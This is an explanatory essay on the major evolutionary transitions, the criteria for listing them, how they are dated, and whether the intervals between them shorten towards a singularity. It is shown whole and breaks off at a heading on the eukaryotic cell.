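# The Timing of the Major Transitions in Evolution and Whether They Accelerate

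## Major transitions, deep time and the idea of shrinking intervals

The major transitions in evolution are a short list of events in the history of life, including the origins of the genetic code, cells with a nucleus, many-celled bodies and language. The British biologist John Maynard Smith and the Hungarian biologist Eörs Szathmáry proposed the list in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. They wanted to explain why some lineages have become so much more complex, even though the theory of natural selection doesn't require it. They argued that complexity grew through a handful of changes in how living things store hereditary information and pass it on, and they used such changes as the criterion for including an event on the list.

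The dates of these events bear on a broader claim that the history of life is speeding up, with each big step following the last after a shorter interval. Some writers extrapolate the shrinking intervals to a date this century when they would reach zero.

### Heredity as information

Maynard Smith explained the criterion in an April 1997 interview with Richard Dawkins, now in the online archive Web of Stories. On his view, what matters in evolution is "the transmission of information, in a quite technical sense". Sex is on the list because it changed how genes pass from one generation to the next, even though the genes are still made of the same chemical. When a bacterium divides, each daughter receives a copy of its one parent's genes, identical except for mutations. A child gets half its genes from each of two parents, so two useful mutations that arose in unrelated families can end up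 together in one grandchild.

The 1995 list has eight entries, which Campbell (2001), in a review of *The Origins of Life*, the authors' popular version of the book, numbers in this order:

1. **Replicating molecules to protocells.** Molecules inside one compartment survive or perish together, so whole sets of them began to pass to the next generation.
2. **Independent replicators to chromosomes.** Once genes sat end to end on one strand, copying any of them meant copying all of them.
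3. **RNA as both gene and enzyme to DNA genes and protein enzymes.** RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, had both stored information and driven the cell's reactions; the genetic code split the work between DNA, which stores, and proteins, which act.
4. **Prokaryotes to eukaryotes.** Prokaryotes are simple cells such as bacteria, and eukaryotes are cells with a nucleus; the eukaryotic cell combined the genes of organisms that had once lived apart.
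5. **Asexual clones to sexual populations.** Offspring now drew their genes from two parents.
6. **Single cells to animals, plants and fungi.** Cells with identical DNA came to do different jobs, and they pass their specialised state to their daughter cells through epigenetic marks, which are chemical tags that help to switch genes on or off.
7. **Solitary individuals to colonies with non-reproductive castes.** A worker ant's genes reach the next generation mainly through relatives that breed.
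8. **Primate societies to human societies with language.** Words now carry a great deal of information between generations, alongside the genes.

Even the order of the earliest transitions is uncertain. In a Web of Stories interview with Dawkins, Maynard Smith put the genetic code first and cells second, and thought that chromosomes may have come after cells. Dawkins remarked that almost every transition except language also involves things that once reproduced independently coming together in a larger unit. A liver cell, for example, may divide for a while, but its genes reach the next generation only through the body's egg or sperm cells. Biologists have since disagreed about which feature should define a major transition. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) includes only events that produced a new kind of individual, which excludes the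 genetic code, sex and language.

### The timescale

Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago, and life has existed for roughly 3.5 billion years or more. Geologists count backwards from the present in billions of years (Ga), millions of years (Ma) and thousands of years (ka), and divide Earth's history into four eons.

| Eon | Approximate span | Share of Earth's history | What the rocks hold |
|---|---|---|---|
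| Hadean | 4.5 to 4.0 Ga | 11% | Almost no surviving rock |
| Archean | 4.0 to 2.5 Ga | 33% | Traces of microbes |
| Proterozoic | 2.5 to 0.54 Ga | 44% | Mostly microscopic fossils |
| Phanerozoic | 0.54 Ga to now | 12% | Abundant shells, bones and leaves |

If one metre represents a million years, Earth's history is four and a half kilometres long. Nearly everything in a natural history museum comes from the last 540 metres. Our species appears about 30 centimetres from the end, and writing takes up the last five millimetres.

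### How fossils, chemistry and genes give dates

The absolute dates come from radioactive decay. Uranium decays into lead at a steady, known rate, and crystals in volcanic ash take in uranium but hardly any lead when they form, so the present ratio of the two metals gives the crystal's age. Fossils seldom contain such crystals, so geologists date the ash beds above and below them. A fossil between beds dated to 560 and 570 Ma must have an age between those two. Where there is no ash, geologists usually use biostratigraphy, which matches the species in a layer with the same species in layers of known age elsewhere. According to *Bayesian phylogenetic estimation of fossil ages*, biostratigraphy is the more common of the two methods. It works poorly for the older eons because distinctive fossils from them are scarce.

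Some organisms left chemical traces but no visible remains. Living cells take up the lighter form of carbon more readily than the heavier one, so ancient carbon with an unusually high share of the lighter form may come from life. Certain fatty molecules in old rock come from the membranes of particular groups of cells. Chemical traces can be older than recognisable body fossils, but they are easier to dispute because reactions without life can produce some of them and younger organic matter can seep into older rock.

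A fossil, however well dated, gives only a minimum age for the group it belongs to. Donoghue and Yang (2016) explain why in *The evolution of methods for establishing evolutionary timescales*. Two lineages separate genetically before they look different, so the first members of a new group are hard to tell from their ancestors. Few organisms fossilise, and the rocks that would have held them may not survive. For example, the oldest definite land plants and land animals are about the same age. Donoghue and Yang think this more likely reflects how little sediment from dry land survives from just before that time than a sudden joint invasion of the land.

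Part of the missing history can be measured. Two sister groups split from a common ancestor at the same time, so if the oldest known fossils of one date from 60 Ma and those of the other from only 40 Ma, the second group must have existed for at least 20 million years without leaving any known fossils. Palaeontologists call such a gap a ghost lineage. In *On the origin of animals and placental mammals*, Álvarez-Carretero, Yang and colleagues (2026) find that ghost lineages among the early branches of the placental mammals, the group that includes mice, whales and people, add up to at least 720 million years. This total is an underestimate because the sister group with the older fossils also existed before its first known fossil.

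Molecular clocks are the main way to estimate the rest. Genetic differences between two species accumulate roughly in proportion to the time since they separated. Suppose fossils date one split to 100 Ma, and the two species now differ at 10% of the positions in some gene. A second pair that differs at 20% should then have separated at about 200 Ma. Real analyses also correct for positions that have changed more than once. The number of differences depends on the product of rate and time, so slow change over a long period can produce as many as fast change over a short one. As Donoghue and Yang explain, more genetic data cannot remove this ambiguity, and a clock always needs fossils to calibrate it. Studies in the 1990s often assumed one constant rate and arrived at implausibly ancient dates. Current methods let the rate vary from branch to branch and report a range of dates.

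Researchers still dispute how far these ranges can be trusted. Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues put the last common ancestor of placental mammals at about 80 Ma, well before the extinction of the dinosaurs at 66 Ma. Budd and Mann, who read the fossil record more literally, place it after that extinction. They reran the analysis with 66 Ma as the oldest permitted date, got an estimate of 66 Ma, and concluded that a clock only returns the limits the analyst puts in. Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues then compared how well the two versions fit the genetic data. The version with the 66 Ma limit had a probability of practically zero, because early mammals would have had to evolve as fast as viruses to fit so much genetic change into the time available. This is a good answer to the claim that clocks carry no information, but their dates are still imprecise. A different assumption about how rates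 vary between branches moved the estimate from 80 to 89 Ma, although the younger figure fit the data better.

An interval is the difference between two dates, so errors in either date affect it. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, date several large steps by the earliest undisputed evidence for each. They note that every step happened no later than its date, and that chemical and molecular evidence would push each date back by a different amount. Moving all the dates back equally would leave the intervals unchanged, but unequal shifts can lengthen one interval and shorten the next.

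### Series that converge

Suppose that one event happens in year 0, the next 800 years later, and the next 400 years after that, with each gap half as long as the one before. The first six events fall in the years 0, 800, 1200, 1400, 1500 and 1550. All later events fall before 1600, because any number of these gaps adds up to less than 1,600 years. If the first gap is *g* and each gap is *r* times the previous one, with *r* between 0 and 1, the total approaches *g*/(1 − *r*). Someone who noticed the pattern in 1550 could predict that infinitely many events would pile up as 1600 approached. A historical series that people extrapolate in this way is called a singularity sequence, and its end date is called the singularity.

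Shrinking gaps lead to a finite end date only if they shrink fast enough. If the gaps are 800, 400, 267, 200 and 160 years (800 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5) and continue in that pattern, they shrink for ever, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no end date. The usual claim is that the gaps shrink by a roughly constant factor, which would be fast enough.

The best-known real example is a list of 28 "canonical milestones" by the physicist Theodore Modis, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil used in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently compiled a similar series. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) fitted a curve to each and found end dates of 2029 for the Modis list and 2027 for Panov's. In the Modis fit, the number of milestones per year equals 2.054 divided by the years remaining until 2029.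 In the toy series, each gap is half the time remaining, so the constant would be exactly 2. Korotayev interprets 2029 as the point after which the pace begins to slow, rather than as the date of an explosion.

A fit this close is impressive only if the compilers had little freedom in choosing the points, and they had a good deal. In the table that Modis prints in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), each milestone is generally an average over a cluster of events. The first mammals, birds and dinosaurs share one date, 210 Ma. The first primates and the asteroid impact that ended the dinosaurs share another, 55 Ma, which is about eleven million years after the impact. Grouping the events differently would change the intervals between milestones. Panov's series, as reproduced in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), has one entry for the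 rise of the reptiles and another for the spread of the apes, which a human compiler might be expected to include because humans are apes.

Another bias is that people know recent events better than distant ones. Modis conceded in 2012, and repeats in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". He replies that a few of the most important events should keep their rank however old they are. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has proposed his own halving series that ends around 2040, similarly suggests in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) that people and history books may give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he imagines a historian in 1525 looking back at three events. Printing reached the West around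 1444, Europeans found America 48 years later, and the Reformation began 24 years after that. The second gap is half the first, so a historian extending the pattern would have expected history to converge around 1540.

Modis's reply would be stronger if the most important events could be chosen without relying on personal judgments of importance. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's criterion roughly allows this, because it includes or excludes an event regardless of its age or fame. They were trying to explain complexity and had no end date to defend. Their criterion excludes dinosaurs, flowering plants and the asteroid because none of them changed how organisms store or transmit hereditary information. Mills and colleagues stress that the framework was never a catalogue of innovations that somebody found important.

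The list of major transitions is still somewhat arbitrary. Shalizi (1999), in *Major Transitions Minor*, points out that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry left out the nervous system because they did not feel competent to discuss it. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, grants that people can define a list however they like, and that the real question is how its members belong together. The list also still ends with human beings. It is a fairer test than hand-picked milestones, but not a perfect one.

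The eight events on the biologists' list are separated by seven intervals, which may shorten, stay roughly even, or follow no pattern. If the intervals filled 4 billion years and each was half as long as the one before, the first would last about 2 billion years and the last about 32 million. If they were even, each would last about 570 million years. Dating errors of a hundred million years could not hide a difference that large. The small number of intervals is a more serious limit, because a run of shortening intervals among only seven can also arise by chance.

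## Which events qualify: the criteria and the lists they produce

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's book contains a second criterion for a major transition, alongside the change in hereditary information (the information criterion). Under this individuality criterion, units that reproduced independently before the transition can reproduce only as parts of a larger whole after it. Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, gives the example of mitochondria, the compartments that supply energy in eukaryotic cells. Their ancestors lived and multiplied on their own, but mitochondria now multiply only inside a host cell.

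Later authors disagree about which criterion was primary. Mills and colleagues treat information as primary, while Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, says the book gave most weight to individuality. Some events meet both criteria and others only one, so the choice of criterion changes the list and therefore the intervals between events.

### Two books in one

In a 1997 review, the evolutionary biologist David Queller remarked that *The Major Transitions in Evolution* was really two books. Szathmáry quotes Queller's titles for them: "The Acquisition of Inheritance Characteristics", about new ways of passing on information, and "Cooperators since Life Began", about independent units that came to form larger ones.

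Queller also distinguished two ways larger units form. In a fraternal transition, units of the same kind join, or stay together after dividing, as an animal's cells do. In an egalitarian transition, units of different kinds join. The eukaryotic cell began this way, when a bacterium came to live inside an archaeon, a different kind of microbe.

The difference between fraternal and egalitarian transitions affects which units can stop reproducing. The cells of a body share the same genes, so most of them can leave reproduction to the egg and sperm cells. A lichen is a partnership between a fungus and an alga, and neither can produce the other's cells, so both must keep reproducing. Szathmáry concludes that the main control on conflict is kinship in fraternal transitions and a fair division of reproduction in egalitarian ones.

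Clarke states the individuality criterion more precisely. A population can evolve by natural selection if its members differ in some trait, the trait affects how many offspring they leave, and the offspring inherit the difference. In a transition in individuality, these conditions move up a level. Single cells meet them at the start, but by the end groups of cells meet them and the cells within each group no longer do. Clarke admits that this is an idealisation, because almost every real organism has some conflict among its parts.

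Many cooperative groups never become an integrated whole. West and colleagues divide a major transition into two steps, the formation of a cooperative group and its transformation into an integrated whole. They find that the two steps together require cooperation, division of labour, communication, mutual dependence and negligible conflict within the group.

### Limited and unlimited heredity

The information criterion also needs to be more precise, because new inheritance systems tend to start with only a few possible types. Szathmáry distinguishes limited heredity, in which a system can pass on only a few types, from unlimited heredity, in which the possible types vastly outnumber all the individuals that have ever lived.

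A theoretical protocell designed by the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti shows the difference. *The evolution of information in the major transitions* (Jablonka and Lamb, 2006) describes it as a cycle of chemical reactions, a membrane and a chain molecule that all grow and divide in step. If the chain has only one kind of link, its main hereditary variation is its length, and chains of up to 20 links give 20 types. With two kinds of link, the order matters too, and chains of exactly 20 links come in more than a million types. With DNA's four kinds of link, a stretch of 100 links can take more than 10<sup>60</sup> forms.

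According to Szathmáry, genes, epigenetic marks and language all went from limited to unlimited heredity. In language, for example, 20 separate calls can carry only 20 messages, while a grammar that allowed any five-word string from a vocabulary of 20 would allow 3.2 million. The shift makes some transitions hard to date even in principle, because a date for language could refer to the first words or to full syntax, and a long time may separate them.

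### The 2015 list, entry by entry

Szathmáry's revised table has seven entries instead of eight. He divides each into three phases, following the biologist Andrew Bourke: the larger unit forms, persists, and then evolves further as a unit. Several events that had their own entries in 1995 become phases of other entries.

The first transition is to protocells, and its informational change is that sets of genes became enclosed in a compartment and passed on together. Szathmáry now treats chromosomes as the last phase of this transition, because a cell with unlinked genes can easily lose some of them when it divides. Suppose a protocell needs ten different genes, has two copies of each, and passes each copy to one of its two daughters at random. A daughter has a one in four chance of missing both copies of a given gene, so the chance that it has all ten genes is (3/4)<sup>10</sup>, or about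 6%. If all ten genes sit on one chromosome, again in two copies, the chance is 75%. Linked genes also replicate together, so a gene that would copy itself faster on its own can't outnumber the others.

The second entry combines the genetic code, translation (the process that builds proteins from genetic instructions) and the prokaryotic cell. Szathmáry calls this a change from an "iconic" to a "symbolic" hereditary system. An RNA enzyme works by folding into a particular shape, so the cell copied the same molecule that it used as an enzyme. Under the genetic code, three letters in a gene stand for one amino acid, a building block of proteins, and the finished protein acts as the enzyme. More kinds of letters would have made RNA a more versatile enzyme but harder to copy accurately. Proteins avoid this trade-off because they don't have to serve as templates, so they can use a much larger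 set of building blocks.

The third entry is eukaryotic cells, in which the genome became divided among several interdependent compartments, mainly the nucleus and the mitochondria. The nucleus also separates the copying of genes into RNA from the building of proteins. Szathmáry argues that eukaryotic gene regulation could not have evolved without that separation.

Plastids are the fourth entry and the only new one. Plants and algae carry out photosynthesis in these compartments, which descend from cyanobacteria that a eukaryotic cell engulfed. Szathmáry describes the informational change in the same words he uses for eukaryotic cells, since a foreign genome also became part of a larger one here, and some plastid genes moved to the host's nucleus.

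For the fifth entry, multicellular plants, animals and fungi, the change is an epigenetic inheritance system with enough capacity to maintain many cell types.

The sixth entry is eusocial animal societies, in which some members reproduce and others work without reproducing. Szathmáry lists signalling and social learning as the informational change. This is the weakest of the informational claims, because Jablonka and Lamb's case for social learning as an inheritance system that holds groups together comes mainly from birds and mammals, while the standard examples of eusociality are ants, bees and termites.

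The seventh entry is human societies with language, where the change is symbolic communication with complex syntax.

The list has lost chromosomes and sex as separate entries and gained plastids. Szathmáry wanted it to be less top-heavy. The revision also affects any test for acceleration. The 1995 list had protocells, chromosomes and the genetic code close together near the beginning of life, long before eukaryotic cells. Short intervals followed by a long one are the opposite of acceleration, and the merger removes one of the short ones.

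### Five hard cases

**Sex** easily meets the information criterion. Jablonka and Lamb point out that it makes the gene, rather than the whole set of genes, the unit that parents transmit.

Whether sex also creates a new individual is less clear. The biologist Richard Michod has argued that in species that must mate to reproduce, the pair is the real evolutionary individual. Herron replies that the two members of a pair do not succeed or fail together, since they leave equal numbers of offspring only under strict monogamy and one can usually survive the other's death. Even anglerfish are a poor example, because although in some species the male may be half a million times smaller than the female and fuses to her body for life, females often mate with more than one male. Szathmáry adds that pairs do not produce further pairs and do not become parts of anything larger.

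Szathmáry's other reason for dropping sex is that it probably evolved along with the eukaryotic cell, since meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, goes back to the common ancestor of living eukaryotes. Sex may have developed from a looser form of gene mixing in archaea. Szathmáry is tentative and says that time will tell whether the demotion was justified. Dropping sex from the list does not imply that heredity stayed the same. If sex and the eukaryotic cell did arise together, the interval between them on the 1995 list was not a real waiting time.

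**Language** clearly meets the information criterion too, and Szathmáry makes a partial case for individuality. People cooperate on a large scale with non-relatives. Grandmothers, who no longer bear children but help to raise their grandchildren, somewhat resemble a non-reproductive caste. Groups also compete, and some do better than others because of their traditions. But he concedes that human groups are too fluid for a major transition "in a purely biological sense". That concession seems decisive, because people still have children as individuals. Language therefore belongs on the list only under the information criterion.

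**Plastids** meet both criteria if one accepts Szathmáry's account of their informational change. The 1995 book treated them as part of the origin of the eukaryotic cell. Szathmáry separates them because they arrived much later, in a cell that was already well established, and because several eukaryotic lineages seem never to have had them. Other eukaryotic cells later repeated the process by engulfing algae that already contained plastids.

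About 60 million years ago, the ancestor of the amoeba *Paulinella* took in a cyanobacterium that became a plastid, apparently repeating the earlier origin of plastids. Szathmáry classes this as a "limited transition", one that had the usual features but did not lead to a vast diversity of descendants. Herron objects that this sorts events by their consequences, and that nobody can yet know the consequences of a recent one. A list restricted to events with large consequences will therefore tend to include too few recent events, leaving out cases like *Paulinella* that would add late points to the series. Milestone lists compiled from memory or from textbooks tend to have the opposite bias and include too many.

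**Oxygen-producing photosynthesis** meets neither criterion. The cyanobacteria in which it evolved still passed on DNA as before, and each cell still reproduced on its own. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry left out vision, flight, warm blood and the move onto land for the same reason. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and changed the conditions for nearly all later life, and Herron notes that several authors have proposed adding it. But importance is a poor test because it has no agreed measure. One biologist might count descendant species and another might look at the effect on the atmosphere. Photosynthesis may still have influenced when the major transitions could happen, without being one itself.

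Nervous systems are the hardest case. Jablonka and Lamb argue that they should count if the hallmark of a transition is a change in how information is stored, transmitted and processed. They admit that they had overlooked nervous systems because they had been thinking about information that passes between individuals, not within one. Nerves carry signals faster and more specifically than hormones do, and they store memories. They also made it possible for animals to learn by watching one another, and such learning can pass from generation to generation.

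Jablonka and Lamb's scoring makes the case for the nervous system look weaker. They record a new type of storage and a new kind of functioning whole, but no additional type of hereditary information and no change in transmission between generations. They give the genetic code exactly the same marks, so anyone who keeps the code and rejects the nervous system needs another reason. A fairly good one is that the code governs the use of inherited information, whereas an animal's memories disappear when it dies unless another animal has learned them. On this view, social learning was the new inheritance system and the nervous system was a precondition for it. Szathmáry leaves the question open, placing nervous systems with the vertebrate immune system in a possible further category of new evolving systems inside an existing organism.

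Jablonka and Lamb also split the 1995 entry for DNA and proteins in two, because the switch from RNA to DNA and the origin of the genetic code were separate changes whose order is uncertain. Their list therefore has ten entries, and one of the extra intervals falls among the earliest events, which are the hardest to date.

### Should a list have one criterion or two?

Most critics want a shorter list. McShea and Simpson (2011), in *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, call the whole framework "philosophically muddled and scientifically casual". They begin with the Great Chain of Being, the old idea of a ladder from lower organisms to higher ones. If the steps from fish to reptiles, mammals and people form a real series, they ask, what increases at each step? An answer would give the series what they call "theoretical unity", and they find no such unity in the 1995 list. This is a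 serious problem for claims about acceleration, because if two events have nothing in common except being on the same list, the time between them doesn't measure the pace of any particular process.

Herron's remedy is to count every event that produces a new population of evolutionary individuals, meaning units on which selection acts, and nothing else. This follows the example of the astronomers who reclassified Pluto in 2006. They had found more than a thousand other objects beyond Neptune, and no consistent definition of a planet would have kept Pluto and excluded the rest. Herron's criterion excludes the genetic code and language, and leaves sex as a borderline case. It adds events that most lists omit, such as the origins of lichens and of colonial animals like the Portuguese man o' war, which is made up of many specialised animals joined together. West and colleagues also use the individuality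 criterion. One benefit is that features such as division of labour are no longer part of the definition, so biologists can ask how often they follow a transition.

The philosopher Samir Okasha reaches a similar conclusion in *The Major Transitions in Evolution—A Philosophy-of-Science Perspective* (2022). He would remove the genetic code, the switch from RNA to DNA, sex and language from the list. He thinks the phrase "the way in which genetic information is transmitted" is too unclear to base a criterion on. He also argues that events that produce a higher-level unit are objectively similar, and that a general theory of transitions is more likely to succeed if its subject matter is uniform. Saberi (2025) develops the objection to the phrase in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, arguing that "information" has different meanings for DNA and speech, and that different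 evolutionary pressures produced the two.

Szathmáry regards the double criterion as "a feature rather than a bug". Anything that evolves by natural selection has to multiply and pass on its variations, so he thinks a history of the great changes in evolution should cover both. He also says nobody claimed that every transition had every common feature. Okasha also finds in this defence the argument that a new level of individual often depends on a new way to transmit information. A body with specialised cells could not hold together if a dividing liver cell produced a random mixture of cell types, and an insect colony could not work as a unit without signals.

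Szathmáry suggests that the origin of the genetic code may also have been partly a transition in individuality. In his scenario, two early cell lineages with only partly overlapping codes come together in one cell. The cell's proteins, including those needed to run each code, soon contain amino acids from both. Neither system can then work alone, which would make the origin of the code an egalitarian transition. This is a conjecture about events that left no direct record.

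The two criteria are linked, but not closely enough to justify a single list. The link is strong for multicellularity and weak elsewhere. Jablonka and Lamb count the eukaryotic cell as a new unit with no new type of hereditary information, and language as a new type of hereditary information with no new unit. Features that often occur together are worth studying together, but an event with only one of them is still a different kind of event. Saberi concludes that the 1995 list can be split into an individuality list and an information list. Claims about acceleration should be tested against each list separately. The choice of criterion also affects which events are candidates for a next transition, and *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) applies the individuality criterion to AI.

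The philosophers Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell object that even the purer list, based on individuality, mixes one-off origins, such as that of the eukaryotic cell, with events that happened many times, such as multicellularity. Herron accepts the mixture and answers that eukaryotes might have arisen elsewhere on the tree of life if they had not arisen where they did. This is a reasonable defence of the category, but it doesn't help with timing, because multicellularity arose more than twenty times and so has no single date.

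### How the choice changes the intervals

Biologists agree on part of the list. Herron compares eight versions published between 1974 and 2021, including his own. All eight include eukaryotic cells, multicellularity and eusociality, seven include protocells or the origin of life, and six include chromosomes. Sex, language and plastids each appear in three, and the genetic code appears in two.

The disputed entries have a large effect on the intervals. Language is by far the most recent, and without it the standard individuality list ends with eusocial insects, which Clarke dates to around 150 Ma. No new kind of individual would then have appeared for 150 million years, even though the transitions are supposed to be speeding up. Plastids add a point between the first eukaryotic cells and multicellular plants, splitting one long interval into two. Plastids and insect colonies also lie off the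 line of descent that leads to people, so an interval that ends with one of them may reflect the pace of evolution across all life, but it doesn't measure how long our own ancestors took to get from one stage to the next.

The table shows how each event fares. "Disputed" means that the authors discussed here disagree or that their own scoring is mixed.

| Event | New way to store or transmit hereditary information | New level of individual | 1995 list | 2015 list |
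|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocells | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chromosomes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part of protocells |
| DNA and the genetic code | Yes | Disputed; only Szathmáry says yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | No | No | No | No |
| Eukaryotic cells | Yes, in how genomes combine and pass on together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Disputed; mostly no | Yes | Part of eukaryotic cells |
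| Plastids | Yes, on Szathmáry's account | Yes | Part of eukaryotic cells | Yes |
| Multicellular plants, animals and fungi | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nervous systems | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Colonial animals such as the man o' war | No | Yes, for the most integrated | No | No |
| Eusocial colonies | Yes, but weakly for insects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human societies with language | Yes | No in the biological sense | Yes | Yes |

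## Dating the early transitions, from the first replicators to eukaryotes and sex

The first three entries on the 1995 list are protocells, chromosomes, and the division of labour between DNA and proteins. They can't be dated separately, because no fossil shows how such early organisms stored their genes. Comparing the genes of living species provides evidence only as far back as the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), the ancient cell or population of cells from which everything alive today descends. All three transitions were probably over by then. Living cells share essentially one genetic code, so the code must be older than LUCA. According to Goldman and Becerra (2024), in *A New View of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*, LUCA also had a membrane, a DNA genome and a complete system for making proteins in most reconstructions. The three transitions therefore have to fall between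 the first habitable environments on Earth, which Goldman and Becerra date to 4.4 or 4.3 Ga, and LUCA.

DNA, however, may be younger than LUCA. Forterre (2024), in *The Last Universal Common Ancestor of Ribosome-Encoding Organisms*, suggests that LUCA still had genes made of RNA and that its descendants later acquired DNA from viruses, once in the line that led to bacteria and once in the line that led to archaea and eukaryotes. The genetic code would still be older than LUCA, which would support Jablonka and Lamb's decision to list the two changes separately.

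The only traces of life before LUCA are genes that had already duplicated by then, so LUCA carried two related versions. *Universal paralogs provide a window into evolution* (Goldman, Fournier and Kaçar, 2026) surveys all the known cases. All of these genes help either to make proteins or to move molecules across membranes, so both abilities must be very old. In *a window into evolution before the tree of life* (2026), a news release about the survey, Fournier calls the history of these genes "the only information we will ever have about these earliest cellular lineages". The genes hint at what came early, but they don't provide separate dates for the protocell, the chromosome and the code.

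### The age of LUCA

Molecular clocks are least reliable at the root of a tree, because errors add up from the tips towards the root and there is no older branch from which to estimate how fast genes were changing there. In most earlier studies, LUCA was the root. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using genes that had duplicated before LUCA. If an ancestor of LUCA accidentally duplicated a gene and LUCA passed on both versions, A and B, then a tree of these genes in living species has the duplication at its root. LUCA appears twice inside the tree, once where the A genes of bacteria and archaea separate and once where their B genes do.

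Every later split between species also appears twice, and both appearances must have the same age. Moody and colleagues built this requirement into their analysis, a technique called cross-bracing. If the A genes alone allowed a date between 2.8 and 3.4 Ga for a split, and the B genes alone allowed 3.1 to 3.7 Ga, only dates from 3.1 to 3.4 Ga would fit both. Each fossil that dates a split also counts twice, which helps because, according to *Challenges in Assembling the Dated Tree of Life*, few fossils older than a billion years are good enough to calibrate a clock.

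Moody and colleagues used five pairs of genes and 13 calibrations to date LUCA. They set the lower limit for its age at 2.95 Ga, from South African rocks whose chemistry suggests that bacteria were already producing oxygen. The upper limit was 4.51 Ga, their date for the collision that formed the Moon and would have sterilised the planet. Two models of how evolutionary rates vary between branches gave 4.18 to 4.33 Ga and 4.09 to 4.32 Ga. The published estimate is about 4.2 Ga, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 Ga. Leaving out each gene in turn gave compatible dates. They also report a composite range of 3.94 to 4.52 Ga, which is probably a better guide to the real uncertainty.

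The rock record can neither confirm nor refute such an early date for LUCA. *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* (Westall 2025) describes signs of life as abundant from about 3.5 Ga and tenuous before that. Rocks from Isua in Greenland, 3.7 to 3.8 billion years old, contain carbon enriched in the lighter isotope and domes that resemble microbial mats, but both could have formed without life. Filaments from Nuvvuagittuq in Quebec, most likely 3.7 billion years old but possibly 4.3 billion, may be fossil bacteria. The oldest candidate is graphite inside a 4.1-billion-year-old zircon crystal from Australia. Its carbon has the isotope ratio expected of living things, but carbon from meteorites or from reactions in the crust can have the same ratio. Hardly any rock survives from before 4.0 Ga, so the lack of fossils from LUCA's supposed time is only weak evidence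 against that date.

### The case for a younger LUCA

LUCA's estimated age depends heavily on the chosen upper limit. Mahendrarajah and colleagues (2023), in *ATP synthase evolution on a cross-braced dated tree of life*, used the Moon-forming impact as the limit and got 4.46 Ga with cross-bracing and 4.49 Ga without it. They compare this with an earlier study that set the limit at 3.9 Ga and got 4.05 to 3.42 Ga. Boden, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems*, set the limit at 4.40 Ga, the age of the oldest evidence of liquid water, and got 4.38 to 4.39 Ga. Budd and Mann made the same criticism of the dates of early mammals, but it is stronger here because an estimate so close to its limit would probably have been older if the limit had allowed it. Moody and colleagues' main estimate is well below their limit. They also defend choosing an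 old limit, because studies that preferred a younger one often assumed that life could not have survived heavy asteroid bombardment before about 3.8 Ga, and geologists now doubt how severe that bombardment was, or whether it happened at all.

Molecular clock dates may fall close to the oldest ages allowed because early evolution was fast. Mahendrarajah and colleagues say that the rates estimated by their clock are too low to explain all the genetic change since the root. Forterre argues that LUCA and its relatives were much simpler than modern cells and therefore evolved faster. A clock calibrated on later, slower evolution would make them look too old.

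The growth of the genetic code could have the same effect. In *Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets*, Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025) assume that early cells built proteins from fewer than the present 20 amino acids. Each time a new amino acid came into use, proteins throughout the cell would have changed in a burst. A standard clock is based on a constant set of 20, so it counts the burst as extra time. To measure the error, they simulated 50 sets of genes that evolved first with 19 amino acids and then with 20. The standard method overestimated the length of the period with 19 amino acids by 181% on average, and the age of the whole tree by 21%.

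Results from real genes were less clear. Douglas and colleagues studied the enzymes that match amino acids to the genetic code, and removed the rule that the tree could not be older than the Earth. The standard method then implied that life began at least 3 billion years before the planet formed, which shows that something is wrong with the method. Their correction helped only a little. In four of seven versions it brought the root between 0.3% and 3.7% closer to the Earth's age, and in two it moved the root further away. Three of five control tests, which the new model should have failed, also favoured it. The team expects a model with many stages to do better, but has not built one.

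Two of Moody and colleagues' five gene pairs encode enzymes of this kind, so the criticism bears on their work. But it mainly affects the period before LUCA, because the code was largely complete by LUCA's time. Douglas and colleagues took LUCA's age from earlier work.

It is also unclear whether LUCA had enough time to evolve. Moody and colleagues estimate that it had about 2,600 proteins, as many as some modern bacteria. Goldman and Becerra calculate that a date of 4.2 Ga leaves only 100 to 200 million years between the origin of life and a cell this complex. According to the biology blog Sandwalk (2026), the survey of duplicated genes strongly suggests that a long time passed between the first cell and LUCA. Forterre says in Quanta Magazine's *All Life on Earth Today Descended From a Single Cell. Meet LUCA* that it is "very difficult to imagine that LUCA was living before 4 billion years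 ago", because the Earth needed longer to cool. The window may be even narrower if the Moon formed at about 4.36 Ga, as a recent argument cited by Westall holds. That date would put Boden and colleagues' LUCA before the Moon-forming impact and leave Moody and colleagues' LUCA at most about 270 million years to evolve.

None of this rules out 4.2 Ga, since nobody knows how long such evolution should take. That date remains the best available estimate for LUCA, but the known biases mostly make LUCA look too old, so a correction is more likely to make it younger. LUCA is very unlikely to be younger than about 3.4 Ga, because Australian rocks of that age contain structures, probably built by microbes, that suggest bacteria had already separated from archaea.

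At 4.2 Ga, all the transitions before LUCA fit into about 200 million years, and the next one took far longer to arrive.

### How the eukaryotic cell came together

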